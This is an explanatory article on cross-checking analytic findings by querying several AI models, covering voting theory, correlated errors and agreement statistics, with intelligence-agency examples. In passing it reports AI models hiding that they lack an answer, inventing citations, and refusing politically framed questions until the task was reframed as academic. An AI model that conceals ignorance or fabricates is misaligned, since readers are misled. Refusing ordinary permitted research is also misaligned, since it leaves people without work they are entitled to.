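# Cross-checking analytic findings with several AI models and human reviewers

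## What triangulation is and why analysts apply it to AI models

Triangulation means checking a conclusion by several methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way. Analysts who work with AI models do this by asking several models the same question, comparing the answers, tracing the evidence to its origin and having people review the result. They check findings, which are conclusions they intend to report. A finding consists of one or more claims, each a single statement that someone can check and judge supported, unsupported or undetermined.

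Intelligence analysts particularly need such checks because their readers can seldom check the findings themselves. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a company that buys a report on a foreign supplier is in much the same position. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, who writes under a pen name as a counterintelligence analyst, says decision-makers delegate both observation and interpretation to an intelligence service.

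### From surveying to social research

The word "triangulation" comes from surveying. To locate a distant tower, a surveyor measures the angle between the tower and a line of known length b from each end of the line. If the angle is α at the first end and β at the second, the distance from the first end to the tower is b sin β / sin(α + β). With a line of 1,000 metres and angles of 60 and 70 degrees, that distance is about 1,227 metres.

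Two sightings give a position but no check on it, since two lines will normally cross somewhere even if the sightings are wrong. A third sighting provides the check. If all three lines pass through one point, a blunder in any single sighting is unlikely, but the position can still be wrong. A compass with a steady error usually makes the three lines form a small triangle, which alerts the surveyor. But if the three stations and the tower lie on one circle, the lines meet exactly, in the wrong place. The main difficulty in cross-checking AI models is also that a shared error can produce perfect agreement.

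Social researchers borrowed the term for studies that approach one subject in more than one way. The American sociologist Norman Denzin distinguished four kinds. In data triangulation, a researcher compares material from different times, places or people. In investigator triangulation, several researchers examine the same material. Theory triangulation means interpreting the material using rival explanations, and method triangulation means studying the subject with different techniques, such as interviews and direct observation.

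Asking several AI models the same question most resembles investigator triangulation, with models in place of researchers. This varies only who interprets the evidence. Varying the data requires sources with separate origins. Varying the method might mean comparing satellite images with customs records, and varying the theory means asking what else could explain the same facts.

Intelligence services use an older term, corroboration, for part of triangulation. If an agent reports that a missile unit has moved, for example, an analyst looks for a photograph or an intercepted message that supports the report. The second source corroborates the first only if it had its own access to the event. If both rely on the same informant, the analyst has circular reporting, in which one report looks like two. Triangulation is broader because it also covers changing the technique, the reader or the hypothesis,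 and because a good check is one that could have contradicted the finding.

### What a language model does

A large language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next in a text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers so that the program gives a higher probability to what actually comes next. Further training, partly on people's ratings of answers, makes the program useful for answering questions. Neither stage of training gives the program a reliable record of where each fact came from.

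To produce an answer, the program picks a fragment according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The choice is usually partly random, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Suppose an analyst asks when a battery factory reopened, and when the model reaches the month, it gives "March" a probability of 0.7 and "April" 0.3. In a hundred runs, about seventy answers will name March. That share shows how likely the model is to answer "March", not how likely it is that the factory reopened then. If most of the training text gave the wrong month, the most frequent answer will probably be wrong too. Reducing the randomness makes the answers more repeatable but adds no evidence about when the factory reopened.

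AI models write false statements in the same fluent prose as true ones, a failure that practitioners call hallucination. An invented citation can have a plausible author, title and page number. *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026), an account of a conference panel by NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, records two warnings about this. Rebecca Hersman of the Centre for the Governance of AI said that AI systems, in the interest of being helpful, tend not to reveal that they have no answer. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame said that no AI can yet explain its decisions and reasoning. Taken literally, her claim is too strong, because current models readily give reasons. But those reasons may not match the calculation that produced the answer, so an analyst cannot settle a doubtful claim by asking the model to justify it.

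Many products reduce the problem by retrieval. A search component finds relevant documents and places passages from them in the prompt. The model then writes its answer from those passages and cites them, so the analyst can open and read the sources. Retrieval can still fail because the search may miss the document that matters, the model may misstate a passage, or the passage may be false. Two models that use the same search index may also be working from the same few documents, even if different developers built them.

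Developers release models in families, whose members share a design or a training lineage. *Multi-Model Strategy*, a guide for humanities scholars with advice for early 2026, gives Anthropic's Claude family as an example: Opus for demanding analysis, Sonnet for everyday work and Haiku for cheap bulk processing. The guide recommends using a different developer's model for high-stakes checks and calls the resulting signals "genuinely independent", but it also warns that all major models share large portions of their training data and so can share errors. The warning is the safer claim, because errors are independent only if someone who already knows the right answer can learn nothing about one model's mistakes from another's, and choosing a different developer does not establish that.

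### How intelligence services use these models

In 2024 intelligence services were cautious about generative AI. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a Washington think tank, reported that analytic managers had banned or severely limited it, and attributed this partly to doubts that it added anything to the work of highly trained analysts. Where managers allowed it, they kept it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents. The CIA was already using AI to sort, translate and transcribe material, according to the Aspen Institute (2024). Its open-source arm also had an internal ChatGPT-style tool, which the Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) lists among the early deployments.

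In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), addressed to officials including the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the CIA. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the memorandum aims to speed up the use of advanced AI across the military and the intelligence community and to protect those systems against foreign theft and manipulation. The National Security Agency plans a new mission centre for AI. In *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, Collins (2026) relays a report from an unnamed source that the reorganisation would begin in October 2026 and reach full capacity in January 2027.

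CIA Director John Ratcliffe (2026) said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, published by the agency, that the CIA would take "smart risks", experiment and correct its course, because no approach to new technology is free of risk. He also said that good intelligence will always require good judgement and that "only people can decide which path to follow". The speech contains no procedure for checking a model's output.

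On April 9, 2026, his deputy, Michael Ellis, described a plan to build AI "coworkers" into the agency's analytic platforms, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). They would help draft key judgments, edit text and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, such as those in Intelligence Community Directive 203 for US analytic writing. Ellis said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but he expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, including some in data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

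Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, but accounts differ on how much people contributed. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no humans were involved in writing it, and The Decoder, citing Politico, describes it as "fully autonomous". The host of the event, in SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, called it "AI-assisted". To judge the report, a reader would need to know what people did between the model's draft and the finished product. Counting the accounts does not help, because they all go back to one speech.

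Ellis also warned in the speech against letting "the whims of a single company" limit what the agency can do with AI, and said the agency wants several vendors. Defense One gives the reason as operational freedom and does not mention accuracy. Still, an agency with several vendors could assemble a panel, the set of AI models to which an analyst puts the same question.

How to validate and cite AI-assisted work remains unsettled. According to a commentary in The Cipher Brief, Ellis said that analysts were already experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite such work. The commentary credits him with four questions, though the wording may be its author's:

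- How should analysts source and validate AI-assisted analysis?
- What level of confidence should accompany machine-generated insights?
- How should analysts distinguish AI-enabled synthesis from human judgment?
- What standards should govern AI-generated content in finished intelligence?

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has a standard for citing open-source material that also covers how officers should cite AI-generated reports and generative AI systems, MeriTalk reported. Pangea Research identifies it as Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 and describes the AI requirements in its 2024 revision as the first of their kind. A citation shows that a model was used but not whether its output was correct, so someone still has to check. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that officers will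 move from collecting and processing data by hand towards overseeing AI systems and verifying their outputs.

### The method in outline

Cross-checking with several models is one way to do that verification. *Multi-Model Strategy* advises a simple version, in which a scholar runs a task on the usual model, runs it again on a model from another provider, compares the results, checks any differences against the original sources, and keeps a record. The guide estimates that this adds five to ten minutes per task. It argues that disagreement is informative because if two models differ, at least one of them is wrong. That is true only if both answers are based on the same reading of the question. One model may date the factory's reopening to its first trial run in March and another to its first shipment in April, and both may be right. In that case the question was ambiguous, which is also useful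 to know before the report goes out.

A finding that other people will act on needs a fuller procedure. An invented example is "The factory reopened in March and now buys its cells from a new supplier."

1. Split the finding into claims. This one contains at least three: that the factory reopened, that it did so in March, and that the supplier is new. A model can be right about two of them and wrong about the third.
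2. Ask the models separately. Each model on the panel gets the same question and the same material, and none gets another's answer, which might pull its own answer the same way.
3. Compare the answers claim by claim. Two summaries can read alike and still differ on the month.
4. Trace the sources. The analyst opens each cited document, confirms that it supports the claim and follows it back to whoever first had the information.
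5. Have people review. A rule written in advance states which claims go from the models to a human reviewer, a step known as escalation. Reviewers also check an audit sample, a random draw of claims that includes some on which every model agreed. Without it, nobody would examine the errors that the whole panel shares.
6. Write the judgement, with the confidence that the evidence allows and with any claim that remains undetermined marked as such.

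### Three things that agreement may show

Suppose that every model on the panel answers "March". What the analyst has learned depends on what the models had to work with.

If the models answered from training alone, their agreement shows only that they reliably produce "March" when asked this question. The month may be correct and widely reported, or one early news story may have had it wrong and hundreds of websites copied the mistake before the developers collected their training text. Fifty more runs would make the answer look firmer but would not show which explanation is right.

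If an analyst gives every model the same trade-press article and the models agree, their agreement shows that they read the article the same way. This makes it less likely that one model garbled the text, but it doesn't show whether the journalist was right. The models can also share a misreading. For example, if the article says that a factory plans to reopen in March, they may all report that it did reopen, and a person would have to check the article to catch the error.

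Independent evidence requires sources that do not share an origin. Suppose an article relies on a company statement to date an event to March, while customs records show cells arriving that month and satellite images show lorries at the gates in the same weeks. If the month is wrong, either all three sources are wrong for separate reasons or someone arranged for all of them to mislead. One model that reads three unconnected sources correctly gives the analyst more reason to believe the claim than three models that read one source. Using several models still helps catch misreadings, because a single model could make the same mistake, such as mistranslating a term, in all three sources.

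## How much agreement should raise confidence

When three models agree on a claim, the increase in confidence should depend on how accurate each model is and how much their errors overlap. An analyst who knew both could calculate the increase. Few analysts know both, so the calculation is mainly useful for showing how much the result depends on assuming that the errors are independent.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

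The French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet published the oldest result of this kind in 1785. His jury theorem describes a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It has four further conditions:

- The majority decides, and the number of voters is odd, so ties cannot occur.
- Every voter has the same probability of being right.
- That probability is greater than one half.
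- The voters' errors are independent.

If voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses make it more likely that most land on the correct side.

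If three models are each right 80% of the time and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, where the 3 is there because any of the three models could be the wrong one. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such models the figure rises to 94.2%, and with nine it rises to 98.0%. But if each model is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a larger panel does worse.

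Real models differ in accuracy. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a distribution free generalization of the Condorcet jury theorism*, showed that in very large groups only the average accuracy matters, and if it is above one half, the majority is almost certainly right. A small panel has no such guarantee. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, so an analyst who knew which model was best would do better to use it alone, or at least to give its vote more weight. In a small group, the same average can also produce very different results. *More, better or different?* (2024) gives the case of three jurors who average 70%, two of whom are always right while the third is right 10% of the time. Their majority is always right, whereas three independent jurors who are each right 70% of the time would reach a correct majority 78.4%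 of the time.

### From a vote to the probability that a claim is true

Condorcet's theorem gives the probability that a majority will be right before anyone has seen the votes. An analyst who already has three answers needs the probability that a particular claim is true given those answers, which can be calculated with Bayes' rule. The odds that the claim is true after seeing the answers equal the odds before seeing them multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting those answers if the claim is true divided by the probability of getting them if it is false.

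Suppose the analyst starts at even odds, 1 to 1. Each model affirms a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2. One affirmation has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which moves the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the errors are independent, the probabilities for three affirmations multiply:

0.8³ / 0.2³ = 0.512 / 0.008 = 64

Odds of 64 to 1 correspond to a probability of 98.5%. If two models affirm and one denies, the denial cancels one affirmation, and the odds are 4 to 1, the same as if the analyst had asked a single model and it had affirmed.

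Now suppose the second and third models just repeat the first one's answer. The analyst sees the same three answers as before, but all three models affirm whenever the first does, so the probability of three affirmations is 0.8 for a true claim and 0.2 for a false one. The odds that the claim is true are therefore 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

The starting odds also matter. If the analyst gave a surprising claim only a 10% chance beforehand, three independent affirmations raise its probability to about 88%, while three copies raise it to only 31%. The rate at which a model affirms false claims matters too, and a single accuracy figure can hide it. A model that affirms 80% of true claims but also half of the false ones has a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Three independent affirmations from such models multiply the odds by about 4, no more than one affirmation from the models in the first example.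 Estimating how often a model affirms false claims requires testing it on claims already known to be false.

Agreement should raise confidence more on open questions than on yes-or-no ones, because independent mistakes seldom coincide when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a factory reopened in one of five equally likely months, and each model names the right month with probability 0.8 and each wrong month with probability 0.05. If three independent models all name March, the odds that they are right are 1,024 to 1. This assumes that wrong answers are scattered across the months, which they will not be if the models learned the month from copies of one mistaken news story.

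### When the models share a cause

Asking the models separately stops them from copying each other, but it does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a tempting mistake to assume that people who don't influence each other make independent errors. Voters in a secret ballot cannot influence each other's votes, but they may all have heard the same witness. If the witness lied, they will tend to be wrong together.

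In a simple example, there is a 0.4 probability that something shared, such as a widely copied news story, makes every AI model on the panel give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time. Otherwise the AI models answer independently, and each is still right 80% of the time. Each AI model is therefore right 80% of the time overall, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the shared cause.

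If the claim is true, the probability that all three affirm it is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.8³ = 0.6272. If it is false, the probability is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2³ = 0.0848. The likelihood ratio is about 7.4, so unanimous agreement raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 88%. For a unanimous panel of nine, the exponent 3 becomes 9, the ratio drops to about 5, and the probability that the claim is true is 83%.

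| Models, all affirming | Probability that the claim is true if errors are independent | Probability that it is true with the shared cause | Chance that the shared cause was at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 88.1% | 56% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 67% |
| 9 | over 99.999% | 83.4% | 83% |

Even when a claim is true, nine independent models would all affirm it only 13% of the time. So if nine models agree, they are probably repeating a shared answer, in which case their nine affirmations are only as much evidence as one. As the panel grows, the probability that a unanimously affirmed claim is true falls back towards the 80% that a single model's affirmation provides.

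Adding models still improves the majority vote. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three is right 85.8% of the time and a majority of nine 90.8%. Only unanimity becomes weaker evidence as models are added. A vote of eight to one is far better evidence here than a vote of nine to nil. The shared cause would have made all nine models agree, so one dissent means they answered independently. The odds in favor of the majority's answer are then 4⁷ to 1, or 16,384 to 1.

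That last result is not a literal guide to practice, because eight models may share a mistake that the ninth happens to avoid. But the same oddity appears in other cases. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, credits Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman with proving in 1984 that, under some patterns of correlation, the most reliable voting rule can count extra votes for an answer against it.

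The value of agreement also depends on how often the shared source is right. If it is right 95% of the time, nine unanimous affirmations give about 96% confidence, and dependence helps the analyst. Pivato cites a similar result by the philosopher David Estlund, who showed in 1994 that opinion leaders can sometimes make majority voting more reliable. If the shared source is right only half the time, a single affirmation gives 68% confidence and nine unanimous ones give 58%, so the full panel's agreement is weaker evidence than one member's affirmation.

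These figures come from an illustrative model in which the AI models either all copy or all answer independently. A different kind of dependence can reverse the fall from 88% to 83%.

### The effective number of votes

Statisticians have a formula that summarises overlapping opinions in one number. It comes from Leslie Kish, who worked on survey sampling, where ten interviews on one street tell a pollster less than ten interviews across a city. For a panel of k models whose errors have a mean correlation of r, the effective number of votes is

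k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

The correlation r is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always err together. If each model scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and v is the variance of one score, then the average of m independent scores has variance v / m. The average of k correlated scores has variance v (1 + (k − 1) r) / k. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives Kish's formula.

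Three models with r = 0.4 have 3 / 1.8 = 1.67 effective votes, and nine have 9 / 4.2 = 2.14. Adding more models cannot raise this number above 1/r, which is 2.5 here. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, classifying how pairs of sentences relate. On the main dataset, the panel had 2.18 effective votes, and its ceiling was about 2.6.

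Kish's formula fits best where the analyst averages numbers, such as estimates of a factory's yearly output. Each estimate's error has a part shared by all the estimates and a part of its own, and averaging shrinks only the second part. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this on rough numerical estimates from 15 open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B. Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced its error by only 1.7%. By Kish's formula, those thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers.

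Using the effective number as an exponent in Bayes' rule can give too high a probability. In the shared-cause example, nine models are each right 80% of the time and r = 0.4 (when all the models copy together, r equals the probability of copying). The correct probability in that example is 83%, but using the effective number would multiply the odds by 4 to the power 2.14, or about 19.5, and give 95%.

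The shortcut can also err in the other direction. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, studied dependence through an opinion leader. In the standard version, the leader does not vote and each voter decides separately whether to follow. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if the leader and voters are equally accurate, the correlation between two votes is the square of the probability of following. A correlation of 0.4 therefore means that each model follows with probability 0.63. Three unanimous affirmations then give a 90% probability that the finding is correct, and nine give 98%. The probability rises with the size of the panel because each model may not follow a mistaken leader, so when the leader is wrong, all nine models are wrong in only about 4% of cases.

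The two cases have the same accuracy, panel size and correlation, but unanimous agreement justifies 83% confidence in one and 98% in the other. No formula that uses only those three quantities can produce both results. Kish's formula was designed to match the variance of an average, whereas how much unanimous agreement should change confidence depends on how often all the models are wrong at once. For three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often that happens.

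Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, shows that the reliability of three voters' agreement can vary widely even when their individual accuracy and pairwise correlation are fixed. Suppose each voter is right 75% of the time and each pair has a correlation of 0.2. In one arrangement, all three are right 55% of the time and never all wrong. A unanimous verdict is then always correct, but the majority is right only 70% of the time, less often than any single voter. In another arrangement, the majority is right 90% of the time, but all three are right 45% of the time and all wrong 10%, so a unanimous verdict is correct only 82% of the time. If the votes were independent, the majority would be right 84.4% of the time.

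The safest way to learn how much unanimity should raise confidence is to give the panel questions with known answers and count how often it agrees and is wrong. Kohli ran this test with the nine-model panel. All nine models agreed on 319 items in the main dataset, and they were right on 90.9% of those, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. The figure applies to those models and that task, so an analyst assessing claims about foreign factories, for example, would need a separate test.

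### What the theory of dependent voters proves

Much of the work since the 1980s has asked when Condorcet's conclusion holds without independence. One set of results shows that a common source, if influential enough, limits a group's accuracy no matter how large the group grows. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) traces this result to Boland and colleagues.

If voters and a leader are all right 80% of the time, a voter can be right when the leader is wrong only by declining to follow and then judging correctly. This has probability 0.8 × (1 − f), where f is the probability of following, and it exceeds one half only if f is below 0.375. Karge gives a general condition that leads to the same threshold here and translates it into a correlation, which must stay below about 0.14. A large enough majority is almost certainly right below the threshold, but above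 it a large majority follows the leader and is right 80% of the time.

The guarantees are also weak for groups of moderate size. In an example by Karge, a hundred voters choose among five options. Each is on average 30 percentage points more likely to approve the correct option than any other, and follows a leader 10% of the time. The theorem guarantees only that the correct option wins with a probability of at least 0.48. This is a worst-case bound, so the true probability may be much higher.

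Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, treat the shared evidence as the common cause of jurors' votes. Jurors infer guilt or innocence from the same testimony and exhibits, so as the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that this evidence is not misleading. If the evidence is misleading in one case out of ten, a jury of any size can be right at most 90% of the time. The accuracy of a panel of models that all read the same trade-press article is limited in the same way.

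Condorcet's conditions of independence and accuracy are hard to meet together when the evidence is sometimes misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters' errors can look independent once everything the voters share, including the quality of the evidence, is held fixed. But when the evidence misleads, each voter is probably wrong more often than right, which violates the accuracy condition. Suppose each model is right 85% of the time on nine questions in ten, and 35% of the time on the tenth, where the evidence misleads. Average accuracy is still 80%, and a majority of three is right 87.4% of the time overall, close to the 89.6% expected if errors were independent across all questions. On the misleading questions, however, the majority is right only 28% of the time, and its accuracy falls towards zero as more models are added.

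Positive correlation between voters can lower a majority's accuracy or leave it unchanged. Kaniovski proves a theorem for each case, both for voters of equal accuracy. The first assumes that all the dependence is between pairs. Under that assumption, positive correlation lowers the majority's accuracy, and adding voters can reduce accuracy until the group is large enough. The second covers a family of cases where correlation leaves the majority's accuracy unchanged. Negative correlation, where one voter tends to be right when another is wrong, can help, but three voters cannot all be opposites of one another.

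According to Pivato, Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the majority of a growing group still becomes almost certain to be right if the average covariance between voters, a measure of how far their votes move together, is small enough. Pivato extends this to questions with more than two answers and to many other voting rules, provided that the average covariance becomes small as the group grows. That can happen in a large society where people influence mainly their neighbours, because the votes of most pairs of people are then almost unrelated. A panel of AI models meets the condition only if the models added later have less and less in common with those already on it. If each new model shares as much training text with the rest as the last one did, the average covariance does not shrink and the theorem does not apply.

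## Asking several models separately and combining their answers

An analyst can combine a panel's answers only if every model has answered the same question. The analyst should therefore fix the wording, the permitted answers and the rule for combining them before any model sees the claim. Choosing the rule afterwards would let the analyst pick whichever one gives the expected result.

### Writing the claim and its answers

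The claim that the battery factory reopened in March is ambiguous, because "reopened" could mean a trial run or a first shipment. The analyst therefore rewrites it as "The factory shipped batteries to a customer in March 2026." Each model then answers "supported", "unsupported" or "cannot tell". The prompt has to define these answers, because a model might otherwise choose "unsupported" simply because it found no evidence. Here, "unsupported" means that the evidence points against the claim, and "cannot tell" means that the evidence is missing or conflicting.

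Models should be allowed to answer "cannot tell", because an analyst has to know when the evidence runs out. *Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation* (Naik, 2024) reports models choosing an answer even when none of the options was correct, and in a count a forced guess looks the same as a well-grounded answer. Abstentions should also stay visible in the tally, so that three "supported" and two "cannot tell" are reported as three out of five. Leaving the option out makes sense in a study of disagreement, such as *Beyond Benchmarks* (July 2026) by the fact-checking company Lenz. Five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, rated 1,000 claims from the company's users on a five-step scale from true to false. Lenz did not let them abstain because some models abstain more readily than others, which would have blurred the comparison of their verdicts, and because users want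 a verdict.

Fixed answer choices also make the models' responses easier to compare. Naik adopted multiple choice because models reworded the same information in increasingly different ways as texts grew longer. Lenz's prompt also gives the date as of which the model should judge the claim and asks for two to four sentences of reasoning before the verdict. Both details are worth copying, and a reviewer can use the reasoning to see where two models interpreted the evidence differently.

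### Choosing the models

The models should come from different families, and each should reach a minimum accuracy on similar tasks. The minimum depends on how accurate the best available model is. If three models err independently and the best is right 90% of the time, their majority vote is more accurate than the best model alone only if the other two are each right more than 75% of the time.

Weak members can cancel the benefit of a large panel. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, a majority vote of twelve models answered 88.0% of questions correctly, slightly below the best single model's 88.3%. The best panel of four reached 89.4%, but choosing those four required knowing the scores in advance. Six smaller models voting together reached 85.1%, below the 86.8% that their best member, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored alone.

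The answers to the test claims should have become public after the models' training ended, because the models could have seen earlier answers in training. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities on questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions settled before its training cutoff and 44% of later ones. On 94 questions settled after every model's cutoff, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth, so an analyst who chose the panel using the older questions would have ranked the models badly.

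Combining models from different families seems to help, although models from different developers still share many mistakes. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compared models' labels for election-related social media posts with the majority view of three crowd workers. Votes among three models were generally closer to the human labels than single models' labels were, particularly when the three came from different families. A vote among five models was slightly less close.

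### Putting the question and keeping a record

Each model gets the question in a fresh session with any memory feature switched off, because an earlier conversation may contain the analyst's own theory, which the model would then be more likely to repeat. The wording should also be neutral. "Confirm that the factory shipped in March" encourages the model to agree, so the prompt should instead ask which of the three answers the evidence justifies. Lenz removed emotive and ambiguous phrasing from its users' claims and gave all five models the same text.

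The order of the options can also affect the answer. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) note in *Theoria* that research on models that grade other models' work has documented effects of position and prompt wording. A simple test is to ask twice, in separate sessions, swapping "supported" and "unsupported" but keeping "cannot tell" last. Reversing all three would leave the middle option in the same place. If a model's answer changes with the order, the analyst should record it as unstable and not count it for either side.

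The record should include the full prompt, the documents, the date, the exact model version, the settings and every raw output, including failures, which are common enough to affect results. Claude Fable 5 gave no valid answer on 145 of Lenz's claims. Lenz reran those claims with Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 142, and listed the answers under Fable 5's name. Lenz disclosed the substitution, but a reader who saw only the results table would not know that about one in seven of the "Fable 5" verdicts came from another model.

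Retries can also leave some models answering a slightly different prompt from the rest of the panel, as happened in Douven's study. Gemini Flash at first gave no readable probability on 88% of questions, and Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer 22.6% on political grounds. A follow-up request recovered most of the missing Gemini answers, and describing the task as an academic exercise recovered most of the Llama ones.

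### Same documents and separate searches

The analyst can give every model the same documents or let each one search for its own. If the models all get the same documents, any disagreement must come from how they read the text or the question, or from chance variation in their answers. Separate searches add another possible source of disagreement, since the models may find different documents, but they can also turn up documents the analyst didn't have.

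Lenz let each model search the web. The five models gave the same verdict on 37% of the 997 claims that all of them judged, but the design does not separate disagreement caused by search from disagreement caused by reading. Running both rounds helps to separate them.

| Same documents | Separate searches | Likely explanation and next step |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | The models read the text alike and found compatible material. Check whether their sources share an origin. |
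| Agree | Disagree | The searches found different material. Compare the sources. |
| Disagree | Agree | The supplied documents may be unclear or incomplete. See what the searches added. |
| Disagree | Disagree | The claim may be ambiguous or the evidence conflicting. Reread both. |

If the models' searches lead to different answers, the analyst can give one model's sources to another in a new session. If the second model then gives the same answer as the first, the sources probably explain the difference. If it keeps its original answer, the two models probably read the same text differently.

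Searches can also return the conclusion the analyst is trying to check. Lenz set four of the five providers to exclude its own website, but the fifth had no such setting. The site still appeared among the sources in 39 of 5,000 runs, and in ten of those the model cited Lenz's published verdict on the claim it was checking.

### Grouping free-text answers by meaning

Some questions don't have a fixed list of possible answers. If the analyst asks who the factory's new supplier is, one model may give a company's full name, another its abbreviation and a third the name of its parent company. Someone has to decide which of these mean the same thing before counting the answers.

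A common automatic method uses embeddings, lists of numbers computed from text so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, computed an embedding for each answer, measured how close each pair was, and merged the closest answers into clusters. The size of the largest cluster showed how strongly the models agreed.

The weakness of this method is that very similar texts can contradict each other. "The factory shipped in March" and "The factory shipped in April" differ by one word. Kallem describes an arithmetic problem on which two models gave nearly identical reasoning but different final figures, because one had made a slip. It is therefore safer to extract the name, date or number first and group answers by that.

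To tell whether two longer answers match, the analyst can check whether each implies the other. "Shipped in March" implies "shipped in the first half of the year", but not the reverse, so the two answers are compatible but not the same. Counting them together would overstate the support for March. *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* (Yao, Mathew and colleagues) includes the relations between answers in the statistical model that combines them, instead of treating any two answers as either the same or different.

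### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of claims on which two models give the same label. It can be high even if the models are poor at telling good claims from bad ones, because two models that label almost everything "supported" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

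Suppose two models label 100 claims. Both label the same 85 "supported" and the same 5 "unsupported." They split on the other 10, and each model labels five of those "unsupported." Observed agreement is 90%. Each model labels 90 claims "supported" and 10 "unsupported" in total, so if their labels were unrelated, they would agree on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of claims. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If the models had agreed on 45 claims of each kind and split on 10, observed agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

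An analyst looking for bad claims can see the problem from the counts alone, since at least one model doubted 15 of the 100 claims and both doubted only 5 of those. All the counts are worth reporting beside kappa, because kappa falls when one label is rare, even if the models are doing well.

Kappa does not measure accuracy or show that errors are independent. If half of a set of yes-or-no claims are true, two models that are each right 95% of the time with independent errors would agree on 90.5% of the claims, giving a kappa of 0.81. Two models that are each right only 60% of the time could reach the same kappa if they were wrong together on about 35% of the claims. Naik found kappas of 0.76 to 0.83 between pairs of models, with raw agreement of 86% to 90%, and took this as a sign that the models were independent enough to catch each other's errors. Those figures are also consistent with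 a good deal of shared error.

For more than two models, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and can count a near miss as less serious than a contradiction. Lenz's five models had an alpha of 0.77, just below the 0.80 that Krippendorff recommends for relying on labels. Pairs of them chose the same label between 49% and 76% of the time. The choice of labels affects how much the models appear to agree. All five agreed exactly on 37% of claims, but on 77% their verdicts were at most one step apart, such as "true" and "mostly true".

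### Majority votes and unanimity

For routine labelling, a majority vote tends to bring models closer to people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models and human coders labelled the same texts. Using the models' majority label raised agreement with individual coders (alpha) by 0.07 on average, and using the human majority raised it by 0.08. Voting reduces the effect of individual labellers' quirks in both groups.

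A unanimity rule accepts an answer only if every model gives it, and otherwise sends the question to a person. The rule's precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and its coverage is the share of questions for which it accepts an answer. In the earlier example of three independent models that are each right 80% of the time, unanimity has a precision of 98.5% but covers only 52% of yes-or-no claims, so human reviewers would have to handle the other 48%.

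Naik ran an early test of the unanimity rule in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 78 multiple-choice questions with answers for India's civil service examination, and human experts found 57 of them (73.1%) correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B then answered each question separately, and Naik approved an item only if all three agreed. Of the 45 approved items, 43 were correct, a precision of 95.6%. When only two of the three models had to agree, precision was 86.9%.

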